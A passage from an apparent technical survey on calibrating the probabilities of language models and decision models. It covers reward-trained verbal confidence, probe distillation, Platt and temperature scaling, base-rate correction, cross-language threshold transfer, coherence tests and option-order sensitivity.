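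Reasoning helps because Bayes' rule takes several steps. A single forward pass has to compute four products, their sum and a division within a fixed number of layers. A model that reasons can write down an intermediate result, such as 0.072, and later tokens can attend to it. The results fit this explanation. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B was off by about three points on prior items, which need only one division per label, but by twelve on posterior items. Reasoning also helped when the task was to give the whole number nearest to a quotient. Qwen3.8-27B got 53% right without reasoning and 98% with it. Jev got 44% exactly right, though 97% of its answers were within one of the correct number.

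Reading the answer's token probability after the reasoning would not recover the 0.38. Once the reasoning has identified B as the most likely label, the model will probably write "B" with a probability near 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this effect in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they averaged the token probabilities of answers that followed written reasoning. The reasoning had usually already determined the answer, so the probabilities were much too high, with an ECE of 0.36.

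Written probabilities can also score better on more ordinary questions if reasoning makes the answers more accurate. On JEVal's questions about agents and tool use, GLM-5.3-Flash's written probabilities had a Brier score of 0.264, compared with 0.296 for Jev. Jev had the lower ECE, at 0.044 compared with 0.074, and the decision model SII-Decision-27B had the lowest Brier score of the three, at 0.227.

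### Training the written number with a scoring rule

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer. Damani and colleagues add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model writes, the reward is

$$r = c - (q - c)^2.$$

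A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that reward is $p^2$. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The first term is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The log score can't simply replace the Brier score, because an answer with an even chance of being right, stated at 50%, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. That is less than the 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated at 0%. Only answers with more than about a 65% chance of being right would have an expected reward above 0.

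Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had reason to be unsure. After its answer, the model wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%).

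Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written analysis. Without the analysis, the model trained with the new reward still had an ECE of 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score but avoids the problem of deliberately wrong answers. The model writes an answer and then its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and applies the reward only to the confidence. Training LoRA adapters on Llama 3 8B with trivia questions lowered ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86.

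Both teams also trained a probe to predict whether answers were right, so here the written confidence and the probe each had the benefit of labels:

| Model and test questions | ECE, trained words | ECE, probe | AUROC, trained words | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| The same model, six unfamiliar sets | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, mathematics | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
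| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| The same model, medical exams | 0.115 | 0.210 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| The same model, common sense | 0.293 | 0.482 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The written confidence ranked answers better than the probe in every row, and its calibration held up better on unfamiliar questions. On common-sense questions, however, reward training did not improve the ECE of Llama's written confidence, which was 0.282 before training. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues repeated the trivia test on four other models, the probe had the lower ECE on all four. The difference was largest for Qwen2.5-3B, at 0.019 for the probe and 0.148 for the written confidence, although the accuracy figures show that the two methods were not scoring the same answers.

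Damani and colleagues' probe may also have been a weak baseline, since it used the final layer and correctness is usually easier to read from the middle layers. But they also compared the written confidence with a much stronger baseline, a second 7B model fine-tuned in full to judge the answers. That model had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the unfamiliar datasets, so the written confidence was at least as well calibrated and took a fraction of the compute to run.

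### Distilling a probe into words

Instead of choosing between a probe and stated confidence, an engineer can use the probe to train the stated confidence. Xi and colleagues wanted calibrated numbers from models that users can reach only through text. They started from the probe that had beaten the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B on factual questions, and used it as a teacher:

1. The reasoning model answers each of 15,000 trivia questions 20 times, writing its reasoning, an answer and a confidence.
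2. The frozen probe gives each answer a probability of being right.
3. A program replaces the written confidence with the probe's number, including any percentage within the reasoning, and leaves everything else unchanged.
4. A second language model checks whether the tone of the reasoning fits the new number. The program keeps at most one response per question.
5. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 of these responses teaches the pretrained-only version of the same model to write them.

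In one example, the model was asked to name the first British city to be a European City of Culture. It answered York instead of Glasgow, wrote that it was "not 100% sure" and gave a confidence of 85. The probe's estimate was 0.665, so the program changed both mentions of the confidence to 66 and left the wrong answer in place. The training therefore teaches the model how confident to be without teaching it the right answers.

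The table shows averages over three sets of factual questions that neither the probe nor the fine-tuning had used.

| Source of the confidence, Qwen3-14B | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, written | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Fine-tuned on the share of right samples | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's score for each answer | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's average score for each question | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
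| ConfTuner, written | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| The frozen probe itself | 0.062 | 0.795 | 0.126 |

The distilled stated confidence came close to the probe but was less well calibrated, so distillation is most useful when the probe cannot run alongside the model. It also isn't clearly better than training directly on correctness. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains the final confidence with a Brier loss, had slightly worse ECE but better AUROC and Brier scores than both distilled versions.

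Labels based on the share of correct samples worked less well for training than the probe's labels, although they estimate more accurately how often the model answers a training question correctly. To find out why, Xi and colleagues combined the order of one set of labels with the values of the other. When they kept the order of the sample-based labels but gave them the probe's range of values, ECE on new datasets stayed at 0.233. Using the probe's order with the sample-based values lowered it to 0.145. The probe's advantage thus comes mostly from how it ranks the training examples.

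Xi and colleagues think the probe's ranking is easier to learn. Suppose a model is asked for the birthplaces of two obscure footballers and can answer only one correctly. If its hidden states are similar for both questions, the probe may give both a score of 0.3, while the sample-based labels are 1 and 0. The student can learn the 0.3 from a general feature of the hidden state, such as how familiar a name is, but it can reproduce the 1 and the 0 only by memorising the two names, which doesn't help with a third footballer. Consistent with this, the students fitted labels ranked in the probe's order more closely during training.

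The student also misses errors that the probe misses. Xi and colleagues examined multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer however they ordered the options. The probe still gave these answers an average confidence of 0.67, and no other source of confidence went below 0.65.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) also uses a probe as a teacher, but the student is a second probe rather than a model that writes a number. The teacher reads the hidden state after the model has answered. The student, a linear regression, reads the hidden state before the answer and learns to predict the teacher's score. It recovers much of the calibration improvement that comes from waiting for the answer, and it transfers to other datasets in the same domain. Someone who runs the model can use it to decide early whether the model needs a search or more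 computation, but it doesn't help a user who can only see text.

### A failed attempt with Gemma

Distillation can also make stated confidence worse. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The study was pre-registered, so its plan and stopping rule were public before any results came in.

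The plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. After training, the AUROC of the written confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the study ended under its stopping rule. The filter had removed 893 of the 2,000 training questions, including nearly all those with a low target confidence. Most of the rest had a target of 95%, so the model learned to write 95% almost every time.

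Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, which was not part of the plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format. But the model now stated only 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% and 77% of those it gave 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. The targets were nearly as extreme, since the model had got either none or all of the ten samples right on 85% of the training questions.

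Accuracy stayed at about 50%, so even the successful version had a drawback. Linear probes on the unmodified model did better, with an AUROC of 0.805 at the last layer and 0.837 at a middle layer.

### When words are the practical choice

Users cannot attach a trained head to a model that returns only text. For such models, it matters when the program asks for confidence. In Kale's tests on mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average AUROC of 0.61 when they stated their confidence before solving a problem and 0.77 when they stated it afterwards.

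Stated confidence also suits open-ended answers, because a model can write a confidence next to each claim it makes, whereas a decision head needs a list of options. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested this on questions with several right answers, such as which films a director made, and had the model rate each item separately. Reward training reduced the ECE from 0.532 to 0.082. Their correctness probe, which can also score individual items, had a higher ECE, 0.112.

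A team that has no labels yet can ask the model for a confidence percentage right away, and asking for several guesses takes little extra effort. The team will need graded answers later to check the percentages.

Finally, some readers need to know why a probability is 0.38. A reviewer can check the four products in the ticket calculation and find a mistake, but a head gives only the final number. Written reasoning takes time to generate. Damani and colleagues' model wrote an average of 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, compared with 92 for the model trained only for correctness, so a program may want to use reasoning only for uncertain cases.

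The explanation can also disagree with the final confidence, especially if training changes only the final number. In Xi and colleagues' tests, about 22% of the responses stated a confidence in the reasoning. The final confidence differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points in 28% of those responses with ConfTuner, but in only 0.1% with distillation, which had rewritten both numbers in the training examples.

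## Recalibration and new data

An engineer who cannot retrain a model can correct its probabilities instead. The correction is a small function that maps the model's probability to a better one, fitted on labelled examples that were not used in training. It can be applied to probabilities from a trained head, a letter readout or a written percentage. How well it works later, for another customer or in another language, depends on how much the new data differ from the examples used to fit it.

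### Three corrections

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, $T$, chosen to minimise the log loss on the labelled examples. If the logit for "yes" is 4 above the logit for "no", the probability of "yes" is 0.98 before scaling. At $T = 6$, the gap shrinks to 0.67 and the probability falls to 0.66. The favoured answer stays the same at any temperature, and a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so temperature scaling cannot correct a model that answers "yes" too often.

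When some questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change which questions look most certain. Suppose the top answer's logit is 0.5 higher than the other option's on a two-option question, and 2 higher than each other option's on a four-option question. At $T = 1$, the top answers have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.71. At $T = 6$, these fall to 0.52 and 0.32, so the four-option question now looks less certain than the two-option one.

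Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$p' = \sigma(ax + b), \qquad x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A slope $a$ below 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and the intercept $b$ moves them all up or down. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, 0.9 becomes 0.52 and 0.7 becomes 0.36, so the second answer changes from yes to no. The order of the cases stays the same as long as $a$ is positive.

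Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. For example, five tickets might have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, with the second, fourth and fifth needing escalation. The second ticket needed escalation but the third didn't, despite its higher score, so the method averages their outcomes and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it creates ties, and in this example it assigns probabilities of 0 and 1 based on only one or two tickets.

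All three methods can improve the reliability term of the Brier score but not its resolution.

Fitting more values takes more labels. Suppose an engineer fits only the intercept, on cases that all have a true probability of 0.7. With 100 labels, the 95% interval for the corrected probability runs from about 0.60 to 0.78, and with 400 labels, from about 0.65 to 0.74. Rare outcomes need more labels, because 400 labels with 5% positives estimate the intercept about as precisely as 100 labels with 70% positives. A few hundred labels can be enough for Platt scaling, according to *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026). Isotonic regression needs enough labels for every step of its curve. A step fitted to 20 labels, 14 of them positive, has a standard error of 0.10.

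*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. It ranked the methods by the change in Brier score, because a correction can lower ECE while destroying useful distinctions. Three methods that fit logistic curves to log-probabilities, including Platt scaling, did best on yes/no tasks. Methods that sort scores into bins did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. Ordinary isotonic regression did much worse than a variant that replaces its jumps with sloping lines.

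In the benchmark, Platt scaling made the predictions of classical models worse when it was applied to the probabilities, as the scikit-learn library does, rather than to the log-odds. For tasks with many classes, a correction with $K(K+1)$ parameters was hardly better than a single temperature, because it overfitted. The benchmark includes no language models, so its exact ranking may not hold for them.

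### Overconfidence after instruction tuning

Gemma 4 31B needed unusually high temperatures. Geuter and colleagues fitted one for each question type on 3,884 questions and got 6.0 for choice questions and 7.2 for yes/no questions. After LoRA training, the temperatures were only about 1.5 and 1.3.

Much of the overconfidence seems to come from the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Geuter and colleagues gave pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models the same plain prompt and measured how far average confidence exceeded accuracy.

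| Model | Pretrained (points) | Instruction-tuned (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.6 | +14.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +1.3 | +23.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +10.2 | +0.8 |

The Gemma results agree with what Kadavath and colleagues saw in 2022. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also found that pretrained models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers, and that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning breaks this calibration. Qwen3.5-4B shows the opposite pattern, so an engineer has to measure the gap for each model.

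Using a single temperature also means assuming that the model is equally overconfident on every question of a given type. The fitted temperatures raised the untrained Gemma's combined score for accuracy and calibration on the whole test set, but lowered it from 76.3 to 52.5 on 35 test questions with exactly known probabilities. They also moved its expected levels on score questions towards the middle of the scale, which made those answers less accurate.

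### Calibrating a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can improve a model's decisions while making its probabilities overconfident. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, using five text classification tasks with 2 to 77 classes. Before any adaptation, a Llama model with a billion weights chose classes better than chance, but on four of the five tasks its probabilities had a worse log loss than always reporting the class frequencies.

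Temperature scaling often failed to repair this. A model may favour one class name whatever the text says, and dividing the logits by a constant leaves that preference in place. A better correction adds an offset for each class:

$$\tilde q = \text{softmax}(\alpha \ln q + \beta).$$

Here $q$ contains the model's class probabilities, $\alpha$ is a single number and $\beta$ has one entry per class. This method extends Platt scaling to several classes and was sometimes competitive with fine-tuning.

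LoRA training gave better decisions, but it overfitted. Fitting a correction on the same examples does not help, since the model is already well calibrated on the data it was trained on, and the correction comes out close to no change at all. Setting some examples aside solves that problem but leaves fewer for the fine-tuning. Estienne and colleagues avoid the trade-off by training twice:

1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the examples.
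2. Fit the correction to that model's probabilities on the other 30%.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on all the examples.
4. Apply the correction from step 2 to the new model.

This method matched or beat both fine-tuning alone and correction alone, on error rate and on log loss, with training sets from 32 to 2,464 examples. It assumes that the second model is overconfident to about the same degree as the first. The second model was trained on more data, so the correction may be slightly too strong, but the results suggest that the mismatch is small. The method requires a second training run.

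### Can one model be calibrated for everyone?

Users of a decision model such as Jev have very different data, and TypeSafe promises all of them calibrated probabilities. Molas argues that no fixed model can be calibrated for all of them. Calibration depends on which messages arrive, and two companies can define spam in the same way but receive different mail. Jev returns the same probability to both for the same message and prompt, so that probability can be right on average for one company and wrong for the other.

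The argument has one exception. A model would be calibrated at every company if each text had the same chance of being spam everywhere and the model reported that chance exactly. Real models are not that exact. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to two kinds of message, one of which is spam 90% of the time and the other 50%. If both kinds are equally common, 0.7 is correct. At a company where the second kind is three times as common as the first, only 60% of those messages are spam. The same text can also have a different chance of being spam at different companies. An email that says only "Please see the attached invoice" is more likely to be spam at a company that receives a lot of spam.

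A user could state the local spam rate in the prompt, but Jev does not always use this information properly. Molas cites a report that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads, and Jev made similar errors on Duan and colleagues' ticket questions. Molas therefore recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores that rank examples well and recalibrating them on local labels.

### Correcting for a different base rate

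If only the share of spam differs, an engineer can calculate the correction without labelling individual messages for a fit. Let $\pi$ be the share of spam in the data on which the model is calibrated. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message $x$ is spam are

$$\frac{P(\text{spam} \mid x)}{P(\text{not spam} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{spam})}{P(x \mid \text{not spam})} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

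The first factor on the right describes what spam and other messages look like. If that stays the same and the share of spam changes to $\pi'$, only the last factor changes, so

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a model calibrated on data that is half spam gives a message a 0.7 probability of being spam. The odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. At a company where 10% of messages are spam, the correction multiplies these odds by (0.1/0.9)/(0.5/0.5) = 1/9. The new odds are 0.26, which is a probability of 0.21. Without the correction, a program that deletes anything above 0.5 would delete this message, although about four in five such messages at the company are legitimate.

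The correction subtracts $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ from every log-odds score. It is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a calculated intercept. With several classes, the program multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to sum to one.

For an untrained readout, the class frequencies implicit in the model's outputs are unknown. An earlier paper by Estienne's group, *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (2023), estimates them from those outputs and replaces them with the known frequencies of the task. This method requires the task's class frequencies but no labelled texts. A company can estimate the frequencies by counting the spam in a random sample.

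The calculation fails if the messages themselves differ. For example, if the second company's spam imitates real invoices, the first factor changes too. Fitting Platt scaling on local labels corrects for the base rate and some other differences.

### Search relevance

*Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev's probabilities on collections from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Human assessors had graded how well each passage answered a query on a four-point scale, and the top two grades counted as relevant. Jev received the same grade definitions, and the researchers added its probabilities for the top two grades to get the probability that a passage was relevant.

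On the 2021 collection, only 66% of the query-passage pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. Jev also scored 1,006 of the 2,786 pairs at exactly 0 or 1, and 158 of those scores were wrong. The researchers replaced 0 and 1 with values one millionth away from them, so each of these mistakes had a log loss of 13.8. Together they account for about 60% of Jev's total log loss.

They then fitted Platt scaling on 2,257 pairs from the 2019 collection and applied it unchanged to the 2020 and 2021 collections. The 2021 passages came from a new corpus.

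| Test collection | Brier, before | Brier, after | ECE, before | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, same corpus | 0.185 | 0.123 | 0.198 | 0.118 |
| 2021, new corpus | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.211 | 0.100 |
| Average of four other collections | 0.197 | 0.214 | 0.175 | 0.206 |

A two-parameter correction removed about half of the calibration error on the 2021 collection, but the corrected probabilities were still somewhat too high at the top of the range. On four collections from other fields, including news and research on COVID-19, the same correction made the average Brier score and ECE worse. This may be partly because a lower grade counted as relevant in those collections. The correction still reduced log loss there, probably because it moved Jev's probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 away from the extremes.

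Recalibration also made the question's wording matter much less. Across eight wordings, Jev's Brier score on the 2021 pairs ranged from 0.196 to 0.322. After a separate fit for each wording, all eight scores were within 0.01 of the 0.147 in the table, so the wording had changed the scale of the probabilities far more than their order.

The team used the corrected probabilities to decide how many passages to return for each query. If the ranked passages have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the rule picks the $k$ that maximises

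$$\frac{2\sum_{i\le k} p_i}{k + \sum_i p_i},$$

which estimates F1 for the returned list. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the values are 0.60, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.67, so the program returns two passages. On the 2021 collection, this rule had an average F1 of 0.638 with corrected probabilities and 0.618 with the original ones, which were too high and made it return too many passages. Always returning ten gave 0.506. The rule therefore gained much more from adapting to each query than from the recalibration.

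### Choice and yes/no questions on 37 datasets

Jev did better on a broader set of tasks. Deußer and colleagues ran it on 37 public datasets without examples or any correction. On 279,925 choice questions from 22 datasets, its ECE was 0.028. It was overconfident on 20 of the 22, most of all on those where it was often wrong. On Emotion, a set of tweets with noisy labels, its accuracy was 58.5% and its ECE was 0.279.

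Jev's probabilities for yes/no questions were too low in some cases and too high in others. On eight datasets with a single question per text, its average P(yes) was 0.465, while the actual share of "yes" was 0.518. In requests that asked about many labels at once, the average was 0.209 and the actual share was 0.041. Deußer and colleagues point out that Jev answers each question separately, so it has no information that a comment usually expresses only one or two of the 28 listed emotions. A single correction for all yes/no questions would have to raise the probabilities in the first group and lower them in the second.

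They used 1,000 labelled examples to choose a new threshold for each question, in place of 0.5, and applied these thresholds to the test data. They did not refit the probabilities. The table gives F1 pooled over all labels for the unfair clauses, and the average of each label's F1 for the emotions.

| Task | Jev, threshold 0.5 | Jev, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair clauses in terms of service (UNFAIR-ToS) | 0.499 | 0.748 |
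| Emotions in comments (GoEmotions) | 0.243 | 0.353 |
| Attempts to bypass a chatbot's rules (ToxicChat) | 0.717 | 0.833 |
| Void clauses in German consumer contracts (AGB-DE) | 0.204 | 0.204 |

On UNFAIR-ToS, Jev ranked the clauses almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994 averaged across labels, so most of its mistakes came from the threshold. On AGB-DE, 0.5 was already the best threshold on the tuning examples and the AUROC was only 0.784, so the weakness was in the ranking. Tuning can also make results slightly worse, as it did for Qwen3.8-27B in detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's rules, where the tuned threshold lowered F1 on the test data from 0.743 to 0.726.

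In this comparison, Jev was calibrated about as well as the untrained letter readout of Qwen3.8-27B. Averaged over the 33 datasets with choice or yes/no questions, Jev's ECE was 0.074 and the readout's was 0.075. The much smaller Gemma-4-E4B had an ECE of 0.184.

### Thresholds and temperatures on new data

A threshold that works on the data used to set it can let through too many errors on other data. Šuppa and Kopčan tested this with translated questions. For each model, they fitted a temperature on 250 English decisions and chose a threshold on another 250 so that 5% of the answers above it were wrong. They then applied both to questions in eleven other languages, keeping the instructions and options in English.

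On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the error rate on new English questions was between 2.3% and 5.1% for the six models that could be assessed. In German and French it rose to between 7.8% and 12.4%, although both languages have plenty of text on the web. It was higher still in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, where Kev-4B averaged 22.4%. On a separate set of questions, set aside until the method was fixed, the error rate for German and French was between 8.4% and 13.2%, so the result is unlikely to depend on one unlucky sample of test questions.

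The same procedure failed differently on MASSIVE, where the model has to recognise which of 60 things a user wants. Error rates mostly stayed near 5%, but fewer answers passed the confidence threshold. For Jev, 46.8% of answers to English requests passed, but only 10.8% of answers to Swahili ones. Its confidence apparently fell along with its accuracy, whereas on XNLI confidence stayed high as the models made more mistakes. The failure on MASSIVE mainly costs money, because people have to handle more cases. The failure on XNLI is harder to notice, since the share of automated answers can look normal while more of them are wrong.

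Temperatures can fail to transfer even within one benchmark project. When Geuter and colleagues applied temperatures fitted on their calibration questions to Jev, its score on their test questions fell from 80.1 to 78.8. For their trained Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted temperatures were below one, which made the model more confident and lowered its score from 66.6 to 64.6. The team then disallowed temperatures below one. This keeps the correction from adding confidence, but it did not prevent the loss for Jev. Detecting such a failure requires labelled examples from the new data, so Šuppa and Kopčan advise fitting thresholds separately in each language.

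## Consistency tests that calibration does not cover

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give probabilities that contradict one another. Calibration compares groups of answers with outcomes, so it does not show whether two answers about the same ticket agree.

Suppose ten of twenty tickets need escalating and the other ten can wait. A model asked "Does this ticket need escalating?" returns 0.5 for all twenty, which is calibrated. When asked "Can this ticket wait?", it returns 0.8 for ten tickets, eight of which can wait, and 0.2 for the other ten, two of which can. These answers are also calibrated. But each ticket either needs escalating or can wait, so its two probabilities should add up to 1, and they add up to 1.3 for half the tickets and 0.7 for the rest. A program that escalates every ticket with at least a 0.4 chance of needing it would escalate all twenty using the first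 question and only ten using the second. Recalibration cannot fix this because both sets of answers are already calibrated.

Probabilities that fit together in this way are called coherent.

### Negations and sums

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev's coherence on 160 items, 100 about whether one sentence follows from another and 60 about what a medical abstract supports. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label X, they asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. In a tenth question, they asked which label applied. The test doesn't require knowing the correct labels, because probability theory fixes how the probabilities must relate. The table shows the average size of the error for Jev and for an untrained readout of Qwen3.8-27B.

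| Rule | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) and P(not X) add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| P(X) and P(Y or Z) add up to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| P(X), P(Y) and P(Z) add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| P(X) is the same in yes/no and choice questions | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Jev's answers vary slightly when a request is repeated, but that variation would explain an error of only about 0.013 in the first row. Its main fault was giving "yes" too high a probability when asked about a single label. The average was 0.38, although exactly one label in three applied, so the three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Rescaling them to sum to 1 did not bring them closer to the choice answers.

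Qwen3.8-27B erred in the other direction, answering "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When the same model wrote its probabilities as text, the error in the first row fell to 0.122 and the answers leaned towards "yes" to both. Because the backbone was the same, the readout must account for part of the incoherence. Jev's design is secret, so its errors cannot be traced in this way. Its error in the first row was largest, at 0.142, when P(X) was between 0.3 and 0.7, and was 0.018 when P(X) was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

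Some of this may be sensitivity to wording. "Not X" and "Y or Z" mean the same thing here, but Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average. Coherence alone also does not make probabilities useful, since a model that always returned 1/3 for a single label and 2/3 for its negation would pass every test.

### Reordering the options

In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,700 exam questions with 4 to 32 options. They presented each question with its options in eight different orders and, for comparison, eight times in the original order. Each option kept its identifier, so only its place in the list changed.

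Jev's accuracy was close to 50% in every order of the answer options, but many individual answers changed. Of the 860 questions Jev 1.14 got right in the original order, it got 239 (28%) wrong in at least one of the other seven orders. Reversing the options turned 113 right answers into wrong ones and 120 wrong answers into right ones, a net gain of seven. It also moved another 176 answers from one wrong option to another.

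Random variation alone would also produce more failures over eight attempts, so the repeated requests serve as a control. Both Jev versions lost far fewer right answers under repetition than under reordering. Twelve open models with a similar interface chose the same option in all eight repetitions for 91.9% to 100% of questions, but they lost 23.2% to 64.2% of their initially right answers under reordering. Four of six generative models kept more of their right answers than Jev did, and two kept fewer, so the decision format does not generally protect against reordering effects.

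Voting across the eight orders improved Jev's accuracy only modestly, and even unanimous answers were often wrong. Voting can remove disagreements between orders, but not mistakes that a model makes in all of them. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly small gain. Averaging probabilities over eight random orders raised its 1.7B model's average accuracy from 67.9% to 68.7%, but took eight times as many forward passes.

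Liu and colleagues also counted how often ten existing decision models were right in every option order tested. In a test of recognising what a user wants, the share of questions that OpenAI's Decisions API got right in every order was 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options, but only 44.2% with 151. Part of this drop comes from the measure itself, because they tested as many orders as there were options, so the API had to be right 151 times rather than four.

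The effect of option order seems to depend mostly on the question. A simple preference for certain positions does not explain it, because one correction per position would then fix it for all questions. In Liu and colleagues' own model, the share of questions answered correctly in every order was 10.4 points below average accuracy, and such a correction widened the gap to 12.5 points. Shuffling the options during two passes of training reduced the gap only to 9.8 points.

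### Keeping the options apart

The order of the options can affect a causal model because later options can attend to earlier ones and because every token has a position number. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (Amit, 2026) removes both effects. An attention mask lets each option's tokens attend to the state, the question and the earlier tokens of the same option, but not to other options. The position numbers restart at each option. One shared head then scores every option.

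On three backbones, the share of answers that changed with the order fell from 8.3% to 0.1%, from 18.2% to 1.2% and from 7.2% to 0.7%. Accuracy on ordinary test questions rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points, but each condition had only one training run. Both the mask and the restarted positions were needed. On the first backbone, 3.8% of answers still changed with the mask alone, and restarting the positions alone raised the share to 12.2%. In a bidirectional encoder like that of Antunes and colleagues, shared positions are enough to remove the order of options within a question, because attention sums contributions from other tokens regardless of their sequence.

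Liu and colleagues used a similar mask, but added a final token that can attend to all the options. Reordering the options then never changed an answer, and average accuracy stayed at 67.9%, the same as without the mask. Applying the mask to the existing model without retraining also removed the order effect, but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Since the weights and the head were unchanged, the order effect in that model must come from how the backbone encodes the list.

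Geuter and colleagues tried an order-invariant encoding on Qwen3.5-4B and found no benefit to accuracy or calibration. Its variants scored between 83.0% and 84.8%, compared with 85.4% for the ordinary letter prompt, and with one run per variant these differences were within noise. The encoding does make answers independent of option order by design, whereas with the ordinary prompt, reversing the options still changed about 6% of the model's answers after LoRA training. These results are compatible with the other two studies, where isolating the options removed most or all of the order effect with little or no loss of accuracy.

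They suggest a simpler remedy, sorting the options by their text before building the prompt. This did not measurably change accuracy, and the same set of options now always produces the same answer. But sorting only selects one order out of many, and a question the model gets wrong in that order stays wrong. Adding an option can still affect how the model processes the others. *Prism-1* (2026) scores each option separately, so a new option leaves the other scores unchanged and only rescales the probabilities.

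Isolating the options hurts performance when they need to be compared. Geuter and colleagues saw the largest losses on two datasets of this kind. *Seeing the Options* (2026) reports that isolating candidates, which could be images, lowered a joint encoder's ranking scores by 1.1 and 0.4 points. *GLiDE* (2026) instead removes the causal mask from its self-attention layers so that all options can attend to one another. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) describes a compromise that encodes the options separately and lets only the resulting vectors interact. Geuter and colleagues also tried an interaction layer of this kind but saw no gain.

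### Lists with several correct options

The probabilities in a choice question must add up to 1, so two equally good options can get at most 0.5 each. In practice the split is often very uneven. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) asked Jev which of ten passages help to answer who is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin. One passage gives each player's birth date, and both passages are needed. Jev gave 0.93 to Rubin's and 0.07 to Sharapova's. Softmax produces this split when the two logits differ by only 2.6.

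Munot tested Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's decision model on choosing the right tools, the supporting passages and the violated articles of a human rights convention. When several options were correct, the highest probability among them exceeded the lowest by 55 to 74 points on average. Every correct option ranked above every wrong one in 52% to 85% of lists, but even the best possible threshold, chosen on the test data, selected exactly the right set in only 34% to 64% of cases. For lists of ten, that threshold was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.25 in an example from TypeSafe's documentation.

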